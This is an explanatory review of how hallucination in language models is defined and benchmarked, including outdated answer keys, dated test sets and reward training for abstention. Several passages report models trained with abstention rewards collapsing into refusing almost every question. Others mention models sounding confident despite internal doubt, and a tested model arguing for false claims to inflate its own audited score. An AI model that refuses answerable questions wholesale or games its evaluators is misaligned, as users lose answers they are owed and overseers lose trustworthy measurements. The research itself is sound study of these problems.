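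The definition has no separate symbol for time. W includes all possible states of the world, so whoever marks the answer must also specify which state is the actual one, and they account for the date when they make that choice.

Whether an answer is correct also depends on P, the policy for which source prevails when sources conflict. Training texts from 2017 give Rio de Janeiro as the latest Summer Olympics host, so the training data supports "Tokyo" only if newer texts override older ones. In Bang and colleagues' Mars example, the prompt overrides everything else, so "Paris" is false.

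The three definitions in dispute can then be written as settings of W and P:

| Definition | Reference world W | Conflict policy P | "Tokyo" in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-based | The answer key | The key overrides other sources | Depends on the date of the key |
| Current-reality | The world when the model answers | Current facts override older records | Hallucination |
| Source-consistency | The prompt and the training data | The prompt overrides the data, and newer data overrides older | Not a hallucination |

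### A common definition or a list of choices?

In their paper's abstract, Liu and colleagues describe earlier definitions as "subsumed" under their new one. DegenAI Labs' *hallu world*, a summary from the group behind the paper, calls many of them special cases that differ mainly in their choices of W, V and P.

The source-consistency definition fits less neatly than it appears to in the table. For a claim about the invented Storyhouse bookstore, T returns "unknown", so the claim isn't a hallucination, although Bang and colleagues say it is. The same problem arises with the correct but unsupported "2016" that Maynez and colleagues counted as a hallucination in a summary about the London mayoral election.

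One solution is to use the rule from the earnings example and treat W as complete, so that any claim it doesn't support counts as false. This gives the right results for Storyhouse and "2016", and it also makes a correct guess at a stranger's birthday a hallucination, as the source-consistency definition requires. But "false" then means only "unsupported", and T never returns "unknown". Since the rules are part of W, Liu and colleagues could fairly call this another setting, though it is a large one to leave to a rule about completeness because it changes the meaning of "false", the central word in the definition.

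Definitions that depend on how a model reached its answer don't fit. A *procedural hallucination* can consist entirely of true statements reached by faulty reasoning, and no sensible choice of W makes those statements false. Kim and colleagues' requirement that the model be confident fits only partly. A grader can treat "probably Tokyo" as a different claim from "Tokyo", but Liu and colleagues concede that hedged claims may need separate rules.

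Even for definitions that fit, the framework doesn't determine which W is right. Bang and colleagues and their opponents could specify every setting and still disagree about which setting should define "hallucination". Liu and colleagues accept this, saying that they aren't trying to proclaim one true definition and that a conflict policy may be subjective when sources disagree. Their framework is closer to a list of settings that every researcher should specify than to a resolution of the dispute.

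The form is still useful for finding gaps. Liu and colleagues applied it to existing benchmarks and found that FavaBench, which marks errors in long replies, is fairly well specified because its search logs record what evidence was available. They found that HaluEval specifies neither W nor V well, so some of its cases remain ambiguous.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) proposes another general definition. It calls a response hallucinatory if the probability that it agrees with the input or external knowledge, as judged by some checking procedure, falls below a threshold ε. This definition allows for degrees of doubt, which T does not. But it has no equivalent of P, so it doesn't specify how to judge a response when the answer is Mars according to the prompt and Paris according to external knowledge.

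### Worlds in which every fact is known

W is easy to specify in a simulation because the program running it records every fact. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models this way in three environments.

The *grid worlds* are small maps with objects, doors, fire and rising water. W is the simulator's state and rules, V is what the agent can see from its position, and P is the rule that the agent's own observations override any written notice. The 33 levels have 839 questions in total. In the *chess* tests, the researchers took positions from online puzzles and played 14 random legal moves to make them unfamiliar. A chess program works out the correct answers to 350 questions.

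The *terminal* tests are closer to ordinary work. W is the state of a Linux computer, and V is a log of up to about 60,000 characters left by an agent attempting software tasks. One agent ran a script that was supposed to train a model. The script counted the training examples and saved a file of weights, but contained no training step. One question is whether the saved weights reflect any training on the data. The reference answers are less reliable than in chess, because a language model wrote the 529 questions and their answers and also rated how answerable the questions were.

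The questions test several abilities. Perception questions ask about something directly in view, and memory questions require the model to keep track of earlier events, such as the number of captures in a long chess game with no board shown. Simulation questions ask what would happen next, for example which squares will still be dry after the water has risen for several steps. Others test whether the model recognises the limits of its evidence. Liu and colleagues ran them on models from OpenAI and Anthropic and on open models such as DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen-3-30B. These are the error rates of three models, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reasoning before they answer:

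| Environment and model | Perception | Memory | Simulation | Limits of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid worlds, GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 5.9% | 25.3% | 0.1% |
| Grid worlds, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 3.8% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| Grid worlds, GPT-4o | 10.0% | 17.2% | 29.0% | 0.5% |
| Chess, GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | Not tested |
| Chess, Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.7% | 2.1% | 48.0% | Not tested |
| Chess, GPT-4o | 51.3% | 91.7% | 53.0% | Not tested |
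| Terminal, GPT-5.5 | 0.9% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 23.1% |
| Terminal, Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 39.4% |
| Terminal, GPT-4o | 35.2% | 34.3% | 35.9% | 47.1% |

In the grid worlds, the best models almost never misread what was in front of them but got about a quarter of the simulation questions wrong. Liu and colleagues report this pattern as consistent across environments, but their figures are more mixed, and a low error rate in one environment is evidently poor evidence about another. GPT-5.5 made hardly any simulation errors in chess or the terminal. Its weak point in the terminal was recognising the limits of its evidence, which it did almost without error in the grid worlds. Opus 4.6 did worse at reading a chessboard than at remembering a long game.

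The comparison with GPT-4o isn't quite fair, because the reasoning models could use 16,000 tokens to think and GPT-4o had only 256 for its whole answer. The tests also date from May 2026, before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

One of the grid worlds contains a problem much like the Tokyo one. A river carries objects along while a notice board shows where they were at the start. The notice was true then, but the model has to work out the current positions from the number of steps since. Liu and colleagues found that models tended to rely on the notice instead. GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers 10% of the time after six steps and 23% after nine. Not every model got worse with time. The error rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended reasoning fell from 21% to zero.

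The questions about limits of evidence depart from the formal definition. In one level, the agent never sees inside four sealed rooms, and the test is whether it admits this or confidently makes something up. Suppose it guesses that a room contains a red ball, and the simulator has put one there. The claim is true in W, so the agent hasn't hallucinated by the formal definition. But if the answer key lists "can't determine", the benchmark marks the guess as a hallucination. It then judges the claim by V, the evidence the agent had. That standard is much closer to Bang and colleagues' view than to the definition the benchmark is meant to apply.

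### A snapshot in place of the world

No program keeps track of every fact about the real world. Liu and colleagues concede that open questions have no single complete W. They recommend a "bounded, task-specific, and versioned reference source", such as a copy of Wikipedia from a stated date or a set of clinical guidelines. The marker then judges whether a claim agrees with that source, not whether it is true.

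Stating which world an answer is judged against changes the current-reality definition. Suppose a tester uses Monday's copy of Wikipedia as W, and Anna Berg resigns as prime minister that night. On Tuesday the model's answer "Anna Berg" still agrees with W, so it isn't a hallucination, although she has left office. Downloading a new copy every day or every hour shortens the delay but doesn't remove it.

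The copy can also be wrong from the start. If it gives the wrong height for a mountain and a model gives the right one, the model hallucinates relative to that copy. A tester who treats the copy as evidence about the world will withdraw the verdict when the mistake is found. But if the copy itself is W, the verdict stands, because the answer did conflict with it. A tester can completely check whether an answer agrees with the copy, but any verdict about agreement with reality remains open to correction.

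The source-consistency definition has the same limit, since Bang and colleagues had to use Wikipedia as a stand-in for training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that SimpleQA and similar tests can test for conflict with training data only if that data contained the answers to all their questions, which researchers generally haven't established.

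In practice, both sides may mark answers against Wikipedia. They would still disagree about whether to use a copy from the model's cutoff or one from today, but a tester can say in one line which copy they used, and a reader can see what it leaves out.

### Wrong outputs and wrong beliefs

Liu and colleagues ask researchers to name W, and they also define hallucination as inaccurate *world modelling*, in which a model's internal picture of the world is wrong and the mistake shows in its output. They write that "error is about outputs; hallucination is about the implied world those outputs assume". Besides planning errors, they exclude *incentive errors*, in which a model may internally represent its uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway.

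The formal test can't exclude incentive errors, because it checks only the claims in the output. When Kalai and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to guess, its error rate on SimpleQA rose sharply, but the instruction is unlikely to have damaged the model's picture of the world. Most of the extra mistakes look like incentive errors, but each contains a false claim, so the formal test counts them all as hallucinations. It also counts a lie as a hallucination, even though the model's picture of the world includes the right answer.

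Liu and colleagues come close to admitting this. They say that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements, and that a model with a poor one could avoid hallucinating by abstaining. If so, an inaccurate internal picture is neither necessary nor sufficient for hallucination.

The chess results make it hard to infer a model's internal picture of the board from its score. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 answered 48% of the questions wrong without extended reasoning and 0.3% with it. These error rates are compatible with the model building an accurate picture only while reasoning, but it may also have had one from the start and needed the extra steps to use it.

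Some researchers go further and argue that models encode the truth internally and that better methods could extract it. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, doubt that this holds for the whole range of rare facts. Where it does hold, a false answer would misstate what the model had encoded correctly.

Liu and colleagues could reply that "world modelling" refers to the world that the output describes, whatever happens inside the model. That would make the definition consistent with the test. But calling hallucination inaccurate world modelling would then mean only that the output disagrees with W, and would no longer explain why.

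### The calibration view

Many researchers, including Kalai and colleagues, see hallucination mainly as a model answering when it should express doubt. Liu and colleagues agree that abstaining helps but argue that it can't correct a wrong picture of the world. In their example, a web page has a Submit button that is missing from an agent's internal picture of the page. A well-calibrated agent reports that it is unsure how to complete the task. This isn't a hallucination, because the agent has asserted nothing false, but the task still fails.

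This is a good reason to want more from an agent than calibration, but it is a weak reply to the calibration view. The agent avoids hallucination while its internal picture remains wrong, as we would expect if hallucination meant asserting too much.

Yona and colleagues give a better reason why calibration isn't enough, although they too define hallucination by confidence, as an error the model states without suitable qualification. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. They also simulated a more realistic model that was well calibrated and wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

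They therefore want models to express doubt instead of withholding answers, in words that match their internal confidence. They call this *faithful uncertainty*. A tester can measure it without any reference world, by checking whether a model expresses more doubt on questions it answers inconsistently when asked repeatedly. But a model with a 2023 cutoff may confidently answer "Tokyo" every time, so that its words match its internal confidence even though the answer is out of date. Yona and colleagues call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and still count them as hallucinations, so they need a W to identify them.

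Calibration also depends on W. Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of a set of answers, and 90% of them were right at its cutoff in September 2023. If a tenth of those right answers are out of date by December 2024, and none of the wrong ones has become right, only 81% of the set is now right. The model was well calibrated on the facts of 2023 but is overconfident on the current ones, so a calibration score needs a stated reference world and date.

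## Measuring hallucination while facts keep changing

SelfAware, a 2023 test of language models, includes the question of which country has the most people, and its answer key lists China. India has since overtaken China, so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how common such cases are and how much they distort models' scores.

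They chose five popular tests released between 2017 and 2023 and had a language model pick out the time-sensitive questions. On 18 and 19 July 2025, their software searched the web for the current answer to each one. They also put the questions to eight models from 2023 and 2024, most of them small.

### An ageing answer key

For each question, Jiang and colleagues compared the key's answer (y), the current answer (y*) and the model's answer (ŷ). They defined three measures, each calculated over the time-sensitive questions only:

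- The *Dataset Drift Score* is the share of questions with y ≠ y*, where the key is out of date.
- The *Evaluation Misleading Rate* is the share with ŷ = y* and ŷ ≠ y, where the model loses a point for a current answer.
- The *Temporal Alignment Gap* is the share with ŷ = y* minus the share with ŷ = y. It is positive if the model agrees with the present world more often than with the key.

Drift ranged from 24% to 64%. Multiplying it by the share of time-sensitive questions gives the last column, the share of the whole test with an outdated answer:

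| Test | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Drift among them | Outdated share of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 14% | 64% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 20% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11% | 28% | 3.2% |

Outdated answers thus affect less than a tenth of each test, but that is enough to change the ranking of models whose scores are a few points apart. The misleading rate ranged from 8% to 24%, depending on the model and the test. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate on four of the five tests. It also gave the most current answers, so the most up-to-date model generally lost the most points to outdated answer keys.

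The drift figures are rough. When annotators checked a sample of 105 questions, they found that the search software had answered 89.5% correctly, though they agreed with each other only moderately. A question counts as drifted if the software gets the current answer wrong while the benchmark's answer key is still right, so errors at this rate could account for up to about ten percentage points of drift. The software could also miss real changes, because it was instructed to accept information that was "not the most recent" if that information gave a reasonable answer.

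BoolQ's 64% is especially doubtful. In Jiang and colleagues' figures, GPT-4o-mini's answers matched the current answer on 78% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions and the key on 73%. They must therefore have matched both on at least 51%, and on those questions the key and the current answer should match each other. The key and the current answer could then differ on at most 49% of the questions. One possible cause of the discrepancy is that a language model judged each pair of answers separately, so its verdicts may be inconsistent.

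BoolQ also supplies a passage with each question, and the passages have aged too. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched the present world 2.7 points more often than they matched the answer key. With the passage, they matched the key 12.2 points more often than the present world. Six of the other seven models also moved towards the key when given the passage. If a model follows an outdated passage, its answer is false under the current-reality definition but acceptable under the source-consistency definition, which gives priority to the prompt.

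### A hundred questions marked three ways

An invented example shows how the measures are related. A model answers 100 time-sensitive questions without abstaining. For 70 of them, the facts haven't changed since the answer key was written, and the model gets 50 right and 20 wrong. The key is outdated for the other 30, where the model gives 12 current answers, 10 old answers that match the key, and 8 that match neither the key nor the current facts.

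By the key, the model makes 20 + 12 + 8 = 40 errors. By the present world, it makes 20 + 10 + 8 = 38. Under the source-consistency definition, it makes 28, provided that the training data supports every old or current answer and none of the rest. The table adds a newer model that differs only in giving the current answer to eight more of the changed questions:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
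| Unchanged facts: right / wrong | 50 / 20 | 50 / 20 |
| Changed facts: current / old / neither | 12 / 10 / 8 | 20 / 2 / 8 |
| Errors by the key | 40% | 48% |
| Errors by the present world | 38% | 30% |
| Errors by source consistency | 28% | 28% |
| Drift | 30% | 30% |
| Misleading rate | 12% | 20% |
| Gap | +2 points | +18 points |

For the older model, the two markings disagree about 22 of the 100 answers, even though their results, 40% and 38%, are close. The outdated key penalises the 12 current answers and the updated key penalises the 10 old ones, so the differences mostly cancel out, leaving a gap of +2. A small gap is therefore no evidence that a key is still sound, and it has to be reported with the misleading rate.

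The newer model is better informed but hallucinates more when scored against the answer key. The two models are equal under source consistency, which counts only unsupported answers as hallucinations. This result depends on the lenient rule that support anywhere in the training data is enough. If an answer must match the data as of the cutoff, an old answer is acceptable only when the fact changed after the cutoff. The older model's rate would then be between 28% and 38%, depending on how many of its ten old answers were already out of date at the cutoff. A tester needs the date of each change to work this out, as Elbadry and colleagues did when they sorted old answers by cutoff.

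### Fixed facts and fresh questions

The easiest way to keep an answer key correct is to ask only about facts that don't change, as SimpleQA tries to do. In the example, this would mean dropping all 100 questions, including the 70 whose answers happen to have stayed the same.

Even choosing fixed facts takes care. One question that Vu and colleagues class as "never-changing" is whether Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* has entered the public domain in the United States. The answer will very probably stay yes, but it was no until 2023. Adding a date to a question, as in "Who was president of the United States in 1940?", fixes the answer but makes the question about history instead of the present.

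To keep test questions current, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) collected about 30 multiple-choice questions a week for *RealTime QA* from the news quizzes of CNN, The Week and USA Today. They posted each set early on Saturday and accepted entries until the next set appeared. Over the first year, GPT-3 chose the right answer 45% of the time without retrieved articles and 67% of the time with articles from a Google search. People using Google scored 97% on a sample of the questions. GPT-3 tended to give outdated answers when the articles lacked the information needed to answer.

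*Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that RealTime QA, a weekly test, stopped updating because manual curation cost too much. Its old questions remain in circulation. The *RealTime QA* page in Stanford AIMS's database of AI tests lists the test as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models.

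Vu and colleagues keep the same 600 questions in their test, FreshQA, and replace outdated answers. They left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, and gave each remaining question a date for its next review. As of October 2024, they updated the answers weekly and asked readers to report any missed updates. They tell users to test models on the latest version as soon as possible after its release.

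Updating FreshQA's answers can also move a question from one group to another. The 2023 version listed "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" as a false-premise question because he had no spouse. If he marries again, the premise becomes true and the question moves to the fast-changing group. Vu and colleagues balanced the groups at the start but warn that the balance may shift.

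Software can do much of the question writing. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) generates questions from recent changes in Wikidata, with no routine human editing. This lowers the cost per question but doesn't guarantee enough good material. Updates to *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a test of models that search the web, are planned only once a year, partly because hard questions are expensive to generate and partly because fresh knowledge is scarce.

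### Questions from dated tables

TDBench, a test by Kim, Wang and colleagues, starts from a *temporal database*, a table in which each row has a start date and an end date. A row might record who was president of Brazil between two dates. The designers first pick columns that together determine another column at any one time. For example, a country and a role determine a name. The software then writes a database query, such as one for the president whose term ended exactly four months before 1 May 2019. GPT-4o turns the query into an English question, and running the query on the table gives the answer. Adding a new president to the table updates all the questions that depend on that row.

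Because the rows are dated, Kim and colleagues could check dates as well as names. They asked eight models who or what was current and required each model to state the relevant dates. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, the models gave the right answer 56.9% of the time on average, but gave both the right answer and the right dates only 35.2% of the time. One model correctly named Sweden's monarch but got the start of his reign wrong. Under the current-reality definition, the wrong date is a separate false claim, so checking only the name misses a hallucination. The 21.7-point difference is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, since the models had to give dates they might otherwise have left out.

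TDBench's automation introduces errors. GPT-4o translated 91.5% of the queries correctly, and the language model that judged the dates was right 91.1% of the time. The method also covers only facts that fit in a table. TDBench treats a row as current if its end date is blank. If a president resigns and nobody fills in the date, the answer key is out of date and the software cannot detect the error.

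### One reform, changed and unchanged places

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards (its smallest units) with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) turns this reform into 7,995 test items. For example, Hòa Hiệp commune was in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province and is now in Ho Chi Minh City.

Most items whose answer changed list both the old and new answers, so a grader can tell an outdated answer from another mistake. The test also includes places the reform didn't change. Phan and Nguyen sort wards into four groups by whether the province changed and whether the ward itself changed. If a model fails on changed wards but not on unchanged ones, it has outdated information rather than a general weakness in Vietnamese geography.

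Seven small models without knowledge of the reform show this pattern. They answered 73% to 91% of items correctly when nothing had changed, but only 0% to 1% when both the ward and its province had changed. On the changed items, 88% to 95% of their answers matched the old map. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an item about an unchanged ward contains the ward's name, and a model can answer correctly by repeating it. The unchanged group also covers only 43 wards.

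Even models that could identify the new provinces often gave the old ones when the question didn't mention the reform. Phan and Nguyen counted a model as knowing about the reform if, when the question mentioned it, the model named the new province for at least half of a set of wards whose old province had merged into one with a different name. At least 20 of the 67 models met this standard. When the same questions left out the reform, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Most of their other answers gave only the old province, with no warning that it might have changed.

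Starting the question with "as of" and a recent month often corrected the outdated answers. Six models then gave the new province every time, although the phrase doesn't mention any change. The measured rate of outdated answers therefore depends on the question's wording as well as on what the model has learned. A plain question makes a model look ignorant of the reform, and naming the reform makes its everyday answers look better than they are.

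Whether a model gives an outdated answer also depends on where the date appears. Chat services often put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. In a follow-up test with 80 addresses and reasoning turned off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province 68% to 100% of the time when the date was in the system prompt. With reasoning turned on and an "as of" date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

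Such hints can lower accuracy on places that did not change. When the question included a date or mentioned the reform, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began placing wards that had stayed in their province in a neighbouring one, and their accuracy on these wards fell by 18 to 21 points. On a test made up only of changed facts, the hints would have looked like an improvement.

Marking is harder when a model gives both answers. In 70% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 named the old province and then added that it had changed. It scored 2% when an answer had to give only the new province to count as correct, but 86% of its answers mentioned the new province. Few users would call such a reply outdated. Phan and Nguyen recommend reporting separate rates for answers that give only the new province, the new province first, or only the old province.

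These results concern one reform in one country, and the questions come from templates. A question that names an abolished district may also lead a model to answer from the old map. This seems to explain some of the behaviour of Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which named the new province first when Phan and Nguyen asked about wards by their new names. DeepSeek and Claude Haiku 5.5 often gave the old province even then.

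### When the evidence changes

An answer key can also become wrong even though nothing in the world has changed. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SciFact, a test of scientific claims. SciFact's key lists as true the claim that ADHD medication doesn't raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A 2011 study supports this, but newer studies with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

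If the drugs carry a risk now, they presumably carried it in 2011. "No increase in risk" would then never have been true, unlike an outdated answer like "Tokyo", even though the best evidence once supported it. The case is also less clear than a change of president, because the newer studies count conditions such as high blood pressure, which the original claim about serious events may not cover.

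Huang and colleagues deal with such disputes by allowing changes to the answer key, a method they call *Audit-then-Score*. A model checks the claims in a test and submits evidence wherever it disagrees with the current label. An auditor, who may be a person or another model, compares that evidence with the reasons already on file and changes the label if the new case is stronger. The model is scored only after this audit, against the revised key.

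Researchers built a test this way from long research reports written by AI systems. Doctoral-level specialists, each working alone on reports in their own field, provided the first labels. The researchers had hidden some claims among the others that they already knew to be right or wrong, mostly because they had planted an error in them. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they audited the verdicts of three AI checkers in turn, each more capable than the last.

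The specialists saw the same claims several times, and nobody tested how much they would have improved by rereading them without AI help. But the first audit suggests that the checker mattered a great deal. Specialists corrected their own mistake on 22.4% of the known claims, and the checker had been right each time. On another 11.2%, both had been wrong, and no specialist found the error. Mistakes shared by the expert and the checker stay in the answer key because revision only removes mistakes that someone disputes.

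Experts spent more than 400 hours on 944 claims. On the main part of the test, the first labelling took 65.5% of their time and the three audits took the rest.

### Comparing one year with the next

Suppose a model scores 60% on this year's edition of a regularly updated test, and its successor scores 70% on next year's. The successor may be better, or next year's questions may be easier. Lai and Huang (2026) point out in *FutureBench*, a test built on dated news events, that replacing old questions changes both the period a test covers and its difficulty. They advise testers to rerun a fixed set of questions, add a new set, and report the two results separately.

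The rules for replacing questions can also bias scores. *EvoBrowseComp* will remove from each edition any question that most leading models can answer without searching the web. Models answering from memory could therefore keep getting the same low score for years, even as their knowledge grew.

Rerunning a fixed set of questions avoids this, but what the questions test changes over time. An event that falls after the training cutoff of every current model will fall before the cutoff of later ones. The same question first tests how a model handles something it can't have learned, and later whether it can recall something that was probably in its training data. Kasai and colleagues allow later systems to compete on an old week's questions if they use only data available that week. A model trained since then can't meet this condition, because its developers can't simply remove the later texts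 from its weights.

Testers can also save the models' replies and mark them again whenever the key changes, which Huang and colleagues suggest as a way to compare results over time. This makes sense for the ADHD claim, since better evidence should correct old verdicts too. But when the world itself has changed, marking replies again can be a mistake, because a true answer about Anna Berg from Monday would fail against Tuesday's key. Under the current-reality definition, testers must mark each reply against the key from the day it was given. *DailyQA* (Cheng and Dou, 2025) makes this possible by storing the answers to its questions for any given date, taken from Wikipedia's revision logs.

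A tester who revises an answer key needs to record why each answer changed, because earlier scores should be corrected if the old answer was a mistake but not if the fact itself changed.

### Who decides what is true today

Every up-to-date answer key depends on somebody's judgment of what is current. RealTime QA relied on the quiz editors of three news outlets, and FreshQA relies on its authors and on readers who send in corrections. TDBench relies on whoever maintains the database. Jiang and colleagues relied on search results and a language model's reading of them, so when their software disagreed with the old key, the software could have been wrong.

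Vietnam's reform is an unusually easy case because a legal resolution determines which province a ward belongs to. Even so, Phan and Nguyen found three wrong ward codes and one missing pair of units in the National Statistics Office's official conversion table, and corrected them by reading the resolutions. Three provinces became centrally run cities during 2026, so the answers to four of the test's items are now correct only for 1 July 2025. Phan and Nguyen put that date in the version's name and plan to issue later versions without changing this one.

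No authority settles most scientific questions in this way. Huang and colleagues plan to let AI auditors handle most revisions and bring experts back once changes affect more than 5% of the labels. They acknowledge that the key could otherwise drift towards the tendencies of the models that revise it. The models under test also supply the arguments for changing the key, so a model that argues persuasively for a false claim could raise its own score. The hidden claims with known answers partly protect against this, but only for the kinds of error the researchers thought to plant.

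## What each definition asks of training and retrieval

To reduce hallucination under the source-consistency definition, a developer has to stop the model from inventing things, usually by teaching it to say "I don't know". Under the current-reality definition, the model also needs current information, which fixed weights can't provide alone. Under the accuracy-based definition, the developer has to reduce the number of answers marked wrong against an answer key, so what the model learns depends partly on how old the key is.

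### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can use reinforcement learning to teach a model to abstain. The model answers practice questions, a program gives each reply a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Kalai and colleagues wanted tests to penalise wrong answers, and several groups have since put similar penalties into the reward.

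Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on four-option questions from medical entrance exams, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. They varied the reward for "I don't know" and tested the models on about 100 questions. These are the results for Qwen-3-4B:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above this chance of being right | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
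|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, four options only | – | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

The thresholds follow from the scoring. A model with a chance p of being right scores 2p − 1 points on average by answering, which is more than the reward r for abstaining only if p is above (1 + r)/2. At r = −0.5 the threshold is 25%, the success rate of a random guess among four options, so abstaining never scores higher on average than answering. The model never abstained at this setting.

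At r = 0.3, the model withheld more answers, which reduced wrong answers by 22 percentage points and right answers by almost 20. When it did answer, it was right 82% of the time, up from 68%. That trade may be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for a pub quiz.

The trade improves if the reward depends on the question. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, had the model answer each practice question several times. If at least one attempt was right, they treated the question as within the model's reach, so right answers earned 1 point and both wrong answers and abstentions lost 1. If no attempt was right, abstentions earned 1 point and wrong answers lost 1. In an early stage, half of the practice questions rewarded only right answers, so that the model wouldn't give up before it had learned to answer. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 19,200 examples from Natural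 Questions, a question set from 2019:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to abstain when unsure | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Fixed reward: 1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Reward that depends on the question | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

Gao and colleagues emphasise the gain over the untrained model, which gave fewer right answers and far more wrong ones. Against a tougher baseline, a model trained only to be right, their method lowers the share of right answers by about 14 points and the share of wrong answers by 27.

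### When a model stops answering

The same kind of reward can train a model to refuse every question. Jha and colleagues' other model, Granite 3.3 2B, abstained on every question once "I don't know" earned 0.3 points. That was better than answering every question, since the untrained model got 47% right and would have lost about 0.06 points per question on average. But a model that learned well would have kept answering the questions on which it had high confidence.

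In a second case, a model learned to refuse even though answering would have earned it more. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia in several steps. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0. With no reward for refusing, the model learned to answer 49% of the questions correctly. With a reward of 0.05 for refusing, it refused 99.9% of them, and so earned about a tenth of what it could have. Zhang and colleagues point out that refusing is much easier than searching, so the model probably settled on refusing before it had learned to search well.

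They avoided the problem by first training the model on 5,000 worked examples from a stronger model and then rewarding it less for abstaining on questions that an earlier version could often answer. A model with the same initial training but no reward for abstaining gave 55% right answers and about 44% wrong answers. With the reward, right answers fell only to 53%, while wrong answers fell to about 28%.

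*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how a model can get stuck abstaining. Suppose the model answers with probability a and otherwise abstains. Each training step changes its tendency to answer in proportion to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 50% but only about 0.01 when a is 1%. The closer the model comes to refusing everything, the less any reward can move it. Developers usually add a second force that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull contains the same factor a(1 − a), so it fades too and can't be relied on to prevent the collapse.

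The collapse requires that answering everything loses points on average. It also requires different questions to share the part of the model that decides whether to answer, so that pressure to refuse hard questions spreads to easy ones. The full proof doesn't cover ordinary language models, so the experiments matter. Within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve.

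Che and colleagues also found that a common training method can erase the effect of the developer's chosen penalty. The method compares several replies to the same question and rescales their scores. If seven of eight replies are refusals and one is an answer, the answer's rescaled score is about +2.6 if right and −2.6 if wrong, whatever the penalty was. A 9-point penalty is meant to make the model answer only when it is at least 90% sure, but once answers become rare, the model trains as if the penalty were 1 point and the threshold 50%.

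They propose having the model always answer and report its confidence, c, from 0 to 1. The model receives a reward of 1 − (Y − c)² for the report, where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a separate reward for a right answer. If the model is right 70% of the time, its average reward for the report is 0.79 when it reports 0.7 and 0.70 when it reports 1, so it does better by reporting its confidence accurately. The finished system then withholds any answer whose reported confidence is below a threshold. A developer could set that threshold higher for a medical service than for a quiz without retraining the model.

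### True when learned

These methods help much more with questions the model can't answer than with answers it learned correctly that have since become false.

Suppose a model has learned a set of true statements about facts that can change, and that each year 5% of those still true become false. However well the model learned them, 5% will be false after one year, almost 10% after two and almost 23% after five. The 5% rate is invented, and a real one would depend on the facts, since football clubs change coaches more often than countries change monarchs. Under the current-reality definition, a model with frozen weights that makes these statements without qualification will hallucinate more each year, while its rate under the source-consistency definition won't change.

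Abstention lowers the false share only if the model withholds outdated statements at a higher rate than true ones. If it withholds half of its statements regardless of which facts have changed, about 45 true ones and 5 false ones remain, and the false share is still 9.8%. Abstention based on uncertainty has nearly the same result, because a model's confidence is almost useless for identifying facts that have changed, as Elbadry and colleagues found. Confidence largely reflects how well the training text supports an answer, and text written before a change may all support the old answer.

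Better awareness of uncertainty probably wouldn't help a model notice outdated facts either. Elbadry and colleagues found that, in the activations of the models they tested, the direction that signals a changed fact is almost perpendicular to the directions that signal error and uncertainty.

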